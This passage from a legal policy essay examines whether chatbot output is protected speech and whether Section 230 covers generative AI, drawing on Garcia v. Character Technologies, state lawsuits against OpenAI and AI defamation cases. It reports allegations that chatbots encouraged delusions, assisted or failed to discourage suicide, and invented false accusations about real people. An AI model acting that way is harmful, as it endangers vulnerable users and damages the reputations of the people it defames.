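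The state would have trouble arguing that professional advice gets weaker protection. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category, although it left states free to regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. A rule against chatbots claiming to hold a license would be much easier to defend in court.

Huddleston discussed the proposal in March 2026 on the Cato Institute podcast *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026). Her Cato colleague Kevin Frazier told Reason that the bill unduly limits access to information. Legislators amended the bill on May 26 and sent it to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows no record of it passing. A separate bill restricting chatbots that talk with children about mental health passed both houses in June and went to Governor Kathy Hochul,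 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

### Whose speech a chatbot's reply might be

These constitutional objections all assume that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces, not just what the user types, which it clearly protects. FIRE argues that prompting is itself communication, even when software generates the response, because the user chooses words to seek information or express a thought. This argument works well for someone who uses an image generator to draw a cartoon they have in mind, but less well for someone who asks a question, because a librarian's answer to a question isn't the questioner's own speech.

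The First Amendment might instead protect AI output as the developer's speech. Companies choose training data, write instructions for their models and decide what the models should refuse to discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer could argue that its choices are similar. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence that a platform's choices might not count as expression if it left them to an AI.

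A third possibility is the reader's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The justices based the decision on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had rights of their own.

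Huddleston uses all three without ranking them. She and Gardner write that a ban would limit "the expression and information rights of human users" and also raise First Amendment concerns for designers. They do not claim that AI systems have rights of their own, and their argument does not depend on it.

The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, an article for the *Washington University Law Review*. He argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The AI has no such rights, and the user did not write the answer. The developer built a system that can produce almost any sentence, including many the company has never thought of and would reject, so Salib considers the output no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. He worries about models that could help someone start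 a pandemic or attack computer networks, and he thinks the government might be unable to stop them if its rules had to pass strict scrutiny. He would still give chatbots some, weaker protection because people use them to learn and to speak.

In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that speech requires an intention to communicate and that a language model has none. They add that if the output isn't speech, users have no right to receive it as speech.

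TechFreedom, a technology policy group, and Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argue that the First Amendment protects a listener's access to information even if the source has no rights. *Lamont* partly supports them because it shows that a speaker doesn't need constitutional rights, but the propaganda in that case had human authors who intended its message. The Supreme Court has not settled whether there can be a right to listen when nobody is speaking.

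The listeners' argument is stronger, mainly because of what the alternative would permit. If a state made it illegal for chatbots to criticize the governor, citizens would lose political information, and it would hardly matter to them that no human had composed it. Salib's weaker protection would probably stop such a law, but it is hard to see what in Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison's theory would. Salib's point about intention is still a good one, and it may justify more regulation of dangerous instructions from a chatbot than a court would allow for the same instructions in a book.

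Child-safety rules may not depend on whether AI output is speech. Joel Thayer, who leads the Digital Progress Institute, has defended age checks in app stores partly on contract-law grounds. A child who downloads an app accepts the company's terms, and states have long limited contracts with minors. The same reasoning could support age checks for companion apps. Its weakness is that contract law traditionally lets minors back out of contracts, which is very different from forbidding companies to talk to them.

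### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. Her claims, none of which needed a law about AI, were that the app was defectively designed, the company failed to warn users of its dangers, and the defendants acted negligently and deceived consumers.

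The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did not rule that AI output is unprotected, or that the app had caused Setzer's death.

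Conway also allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. A federal appeals court had drawn the same line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), when it refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a defective product after two people relied on the book and became gravely ill. The line is harder to draw for a companion chatbot, because if the alleged defect is that the character was too affectionate, the design and the words are nearly the same thing.

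The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review Conway's order. They did not disclose the terms.

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and a day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Huddleston could fairly cite this as a company fixing a problem without a statute, but the timing makes it poor evidence that companies will act without legal pressure.

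### Whether existing law is enough

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

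Huddleston's approach depends on suits like these succeeding when they are justified, and the claim about safety promises can probably succeed. OpenAI's statements to customers about its product are the company's own speech, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A judge could rule for the states on that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. The remedy might be modest, however, because a company could stop deceiving people by no longer calling its chatbot safe, without making the chatbot any less dangerous.

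The allegations about the replies themselves are harder to decide. A judge would face the question that Conway left open, and would also have to decide whether a company has a duty to discourage a user from suicide. The law usually imposes no such duty on strangers, but it does on some people with a special responsibility, such as a psychiatrist treating a patient. Judges could extend the duty to chatbot companies case by case, but this would take years and begin only after people had been hurt.

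Existing law can also restrict speech at least as much as a new statute. In a settlement with OpenAI, the states could demand age checks for every user and a list of subjects that ChatGPT must avoid with teenagers. The company might well agree in order to end the cases, and no court would have to decide whether those terms were the least restrictive means.

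## From Section 230 and online platforms to generative AI

If eight states sued a social media company over its users' posts, the company would probably ask a judge to dismiss the case under Section 230. OpenAI can't count on that defense, because ChatGPT itself produced the replies that the states complain about. Huddleston has defended Section 230 since at least 2020, and she worries that recent rulings against social media companies will leave AI companies without its protection.

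### The moderator's dilemma

Suppose a customer writes on a review website that a plumber stole her necklace, and the plumber says this is a lie. Section 230 bars courts from treating the site as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so the plumber can sue the customer but generally not the site. It also protects moderation, so if the site's owners remove a review in good faith because they find it objectionable, its writer generally can't win damages from them.

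Neither protection blocks federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and neither covers content that the site helped to create. If the owners add their own sentence calling the plumber a thief, he can sue them over it. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it, and that phrase is the main obstacle for AI companies seeking these protections.

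Congress passed the law after two court rulings that together discouraged online services from moderating. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe because the company had no reason to know what was in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which set rules for its message boards and removed some posts, could be liable as a publisher for the posts it left up. Under those rulings, the plumbing site would have had to either check every review and delete anything risky, or stop moderating and put up with spam and abuse. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to end this "moderator's dilemma."

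### Her defense of the law for platforms

In *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law*, Skorup and Huddleston (2020) argue that courts had been limiting publishers' liability for decades before Section 230. They are responding to critics, who often say the law gave internet companies a privilege nobody else had. Under the old rule, anyone who repeated a libel was as liable as its author. In 1933 the Florida Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to a newspaper that had reprinted a wire-service story, because no paper could afford to verify every dispatch. Other courts later protected magazines and broadcasters in similar ways. Skorup and Huddleston think judges would probably have done the same for websites eventually, and that Section 230 protected them sooner.

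The history is useful, but the earlier protection was narrower than Section 230's. The Florida court still allowed suits against careless newspapers, whereas in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after the victim of a hoax had told the company about the posts.

Skorup and Huddleston do think some liability for platforms that ignore complaints can work, provided that people broadly agree the content has little value as speech, simple software or untrained staff can recognize it, and removing it takes down little legitimate speech. Images of child sexual abuse meet these conditions, but the accusation against the plumber doesn't because a moderator can't tell from a review whether he took the necklace.

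Huddleston turned to competition in *Section 230 as a Pro-Competition Policy*, which she wrote at the American Action Forum in 2020, and developed the argument in a January 2022 paper for the Cato Institute. Facebook can afford lawyers and thousands of moderators, so she expects a weaker Section 230 to hurt its smaller rivals more. The law also lets a site choose its audience, such as political conservatives, gay users or stamp collectors, and moderate to suit them. She doubts that Congress could protect small companies by exempting them from the changes. Reddit had 430 million monthly users and about 350 employees when she wrote, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it large or small.

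In a February 2026 paper for the Cato Institute, her colleague David Inserra cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt. It found that 28 percent of social media startups succeeded, compared with slightly less than 8 percent of digital music startups, which work under stricter copyright rules. However, music startups also have to buy licenses from record companies, so liability can't explain the whole gap. A few large companies also came to dominate social media while Section 230 was in force. Huddleston attributes that to users' preferences and to network effects, in which people join the service their friends already use. Her explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that Section 230 helps competition only to a limited extent.

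### From *Moody* to *Anderson*

Section 230 doesn't mention recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks existing content for each user. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook had lost Section 230's protection by suggesting Hamas content to users. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, reasoning that arranging other people's content is part of what publishers do. Judge Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part, worried that such algorithms could lead people "further down dark paths." The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, but it found that the plaintiffs had no good claim under terrorism law and did not decide how Section 230 applied.

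*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate content. NetChoice, Huddleston's former employer, challenged both laws. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed.

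Less than two months later, the Third Circuit used that explanation against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, had died after trying the "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother said TikTok's For You page had recommended a video of it. The court reasoned that the page was TikTok's own expression under *Moody*, so Section 230, which covers only information from others, did not cover the recommendation. It stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video. The ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok* let the case continue without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

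The last step of this reasoning is weak. A poetry anthology's editor expresses a view by choosing the poems, but other people still wrote them, and Section 230 protects publishers of other people's work. The Court in *Moody* also set aside feeds that respond only to a user's behavior, so it did not settle to what extent personalized feeds are expression. The family's best answer is that TikTok's software, not the person who made the video, showed it to a ten-year-old.

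Huddleston predicts a new moderator's dilemma in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, an article for the *George Mason Law Review*. A platform could keep its recommendations but drop subjects that might lead to a lawsuit, such as religion (for fear of promoting extremism) or dieting (for fear of promoting eating disorders). Or it could stop making recommendations, which would let the loudest and best-known accounts crowd out the rest. Smaller companies might sell to a larger one or stop carrying users' content.

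She also warns that platforms might lose the algorithms that catch spam and sexual predators. This warning goes too far, because *Anderson* was about promoting a video, and Section 230's second protection separately covers good-faith removal. The plumbing site could still use software to delete fake reviews, though putting a review under the heading "recommended for you" would be riskier. Platforms still run personalized feeds in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, where the decision binds federal courts, so they have not chosen the more drastic option there. It is much harder to know what they have stopped recommending in those feeds.

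### What she claims about AI

Huddleston's claim about generative AI is narrower than her defense of platforms. She leaves open when Section 230 protects a generative AI product, which she writes is too large a question for her article. But if courts deny protection to algorithms or recommendations, she thinks AI products are also "unlikely to receive this protection," since a language model gathers large amounts of information and answers with "a form of recommendation." She adds that uncertainty about protection could deter companies from developing generative AI or building it into services that carry users' content.

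She also writes that Section 230's authors "have not clearly stated" whether it fully covers what services like ChatGPT create. That appears to conflict with her own footnote, which cites an interview whose headline gives a co-author's view that the law doesn't protect chatbots. Inserra's Cato Institute paper reports that both Cox and Wyden have said they don't believe the law applies to generative AI. Their opinions don't bind a court, but Huddleston relies on the same two men when she argues that the law covers recommendation algorithms.

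Investment has not matched her prediction so far. Companies have invested heavily in generative AI while its legal status remained unsettled. The uncertainty may matter more to a small firm, because a lawsuit that Google could easily afford could bankrupt it.

### Whether an answer is a recommendation

TikTok recommends videos that somebody has already made. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and the resulting sentences may never have appeared before. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) accordingly treats AI that generates content and AI that curates it as separate problems. Huddleston's description fits a chatbot that answers a question about plumbers by listing three reviews with links, but not a chatbot that invents a fraud conviction for one of the plumbers.

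Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. The company says the overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it over its sales practices. If no other website had made that accusation, Wolf River has no other author to sue, and it is difficult to see whose information Google was passing on. In a similar case, a Munich court treated Google's overviews as the company's own content after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court found that the software had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, Techdirt reported in July 2026. Section 230 does not apply in Germany, but an American judge would face much the same question about who wrote the overview.

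The lawyer Jess Miers argues that Section 230 should cover chatbots because their output derives from the user's prompt and from material that other people wrote, so the company isn't its author in the relevant sense. American courts have already moved somewhat in this direction. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google after a search snippet ran together text from two legal cases and seemed to connect a man with a crime against a child. The snippet was misleading, but its words came from someone else's page.

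Miers's argument is strongest when the user supplies the harmful part. If someone tells a chatbot to write a post saying that their landlord was convicted of arson, the accusation is the user's. If the user only asks whether the landlord has a criminal record and the chatbot invents the arson, the prompt contributed very little. Pointing to the training data doesn't help the argument much either. A Daily Journal article on chatbot defamation says the "remix" defense should fail when the plaintiff can show that the falsehood did not exist anywhere before. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people who defame someone aren't excused because they, too, were rearranging words they had come across. Because Section 230's definition of a content provider includes anyone who develops content even in part, a company could share responsibility with a malicious user if its chatbot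 added a date and a courtroom scene to the story about the landlord.

Cox's reading is better for invented facts, but many products are harder to classify. Suppose the plumbing site adds a tool that condenses forty reviews into a paragraph. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that such a summary might count as new content. The law firm also reports that the federal trial court in Northern California held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, in 2024 and 2026, the same court held that tools that revise or enhance advertisements might fall outside Section 230, depending on how much they contribute. Huddleston's concern about investment is probably most reasonable here, because a small site can't easily tell beforehand how much its tool can contribute before the site risks losing protection.

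### Claiming both protections

An AI company that relies on the First Amendment as a speaker has to argue that an answer reflects its own choices. Succeeding with that argument is likely to weaken its Section 230 defense, which requires it to argue that somebody else provided the information.

Social media companies can often avoid the contradiction, because choosing a video and making it are separate acts. In July 2025 a New York appeals court ruled 3 to 2 that both protections barred claims over the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket, according to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. The majority reasoned that Section 230 applied if the recommended posts remained other people's content, and that the First Amendment applied if the algorithms turned them into the companies' own. The case has since gone to New York's highest court, and the Knight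 Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) records a brief filed there at the end of July.

A chatbot makes the editorial choice and produces the words at the same time, so it is harder for the company to claim the output as its own speech under the First Amendment and as someone else's information under Section 230. The company can argue the two defenses as alternatives, as defendants often do. It can also rely on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, without calling itself the speaker. But to use Section 230, it would still have to show that the information came from someone else.

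How much protection a company loses without Section 230 depends on the claim against it. Huddleston notes that courts rejected the claim that Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" had incited a teenager's suicide, and she thinks similar claims about recommendation algorithms would probably fail. The First Amendment gives a good deal of protection to disturbing ideas but much less to a false statement that a solar company is in trouble with the attorney general, so both Section 230 and the First Amendment could fail to protect Google in Wolf River's case.

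### The cost of winning late

Huddleston replies that a First Amendment defense may succeed too late to save a small firm. Section 230 is valuable because a judge can often apply it at the start, before the two sides demand each other's emails and question witnesses. Inserra's paper cites figures from Engine, a startup advocacy group. A motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while later stages can cost hundreds of thousands. In her 2022 paper, Huddleston mentioned Veoh, a video site that fought copyright claims and went bankrupt even though it was winning in court.

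A libel case against OpenAI supports her. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued in June 2023, and OpenAI won in May 2025 under ordinary libel law, without using Section 230. OpenAI could afford two years of litigation, which many startups could not. But judges sometimes also dismiss cases early on First Amendment grounds, and many states have laws that speed up the dismissal of weak suits over speech. There is still a gap between the Section 230 and First Amendment defenses, but its size varies a lot by state and by claim.

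The Ninth Circuit narrowed that gap on August 10, 2026, by making Section 230 less useful. Meta and TikTok had tried to appeal immediately when a trial judge refused to dismiss claims that their products harm young people. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The companies must now wait until the trial court has finished before they can appeal. Masnick argued in Techdirt that this removes the most important part of the law, and that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now go forward. But a trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset, and the appeals court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal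 Section 230 Losses* (2026).

Massachusetts's highest court had allowed Meta an immediate appeal in April, but Meta lost. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court held that Section 230 does not bar claims that Instagram's design addicts children, because the alleged harm comes from the design, not from what users post. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a chatbot's design without settling who wrote its replies.

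Many of the early chatbot cases have not depended on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In July a judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that Google's AI had made about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment against a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

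### Whether Congress should settle it

Senator Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and Senator Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Huddleston would rather leave the question to the Supreme Court. She fears that if Congress reopened the law, even for a good reason, members of both parties would use the chance to gut it. She cites a 2018 amendment on sex trafficking, after which Craigslist closed its personal ads.

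Inserra goes further than Huddleston. He expects many judges to find that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, and he thinks the industry may need additional legal protection. Huddleston generally opposes laws written for AI, but a statute providing that protection might fit her exception for laws that remove obstacles to AI-assisted speech. The White House has proposed a similar protection in its AI framework, under which state law would not hold developers responsible for other people's illegal uses of their models, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains. That could help a company whose user asked for a libelous post about a landlord, but it probably wouldn't help Google against Wolf River, since the people who searched for Wolf River did nothing unlawful.
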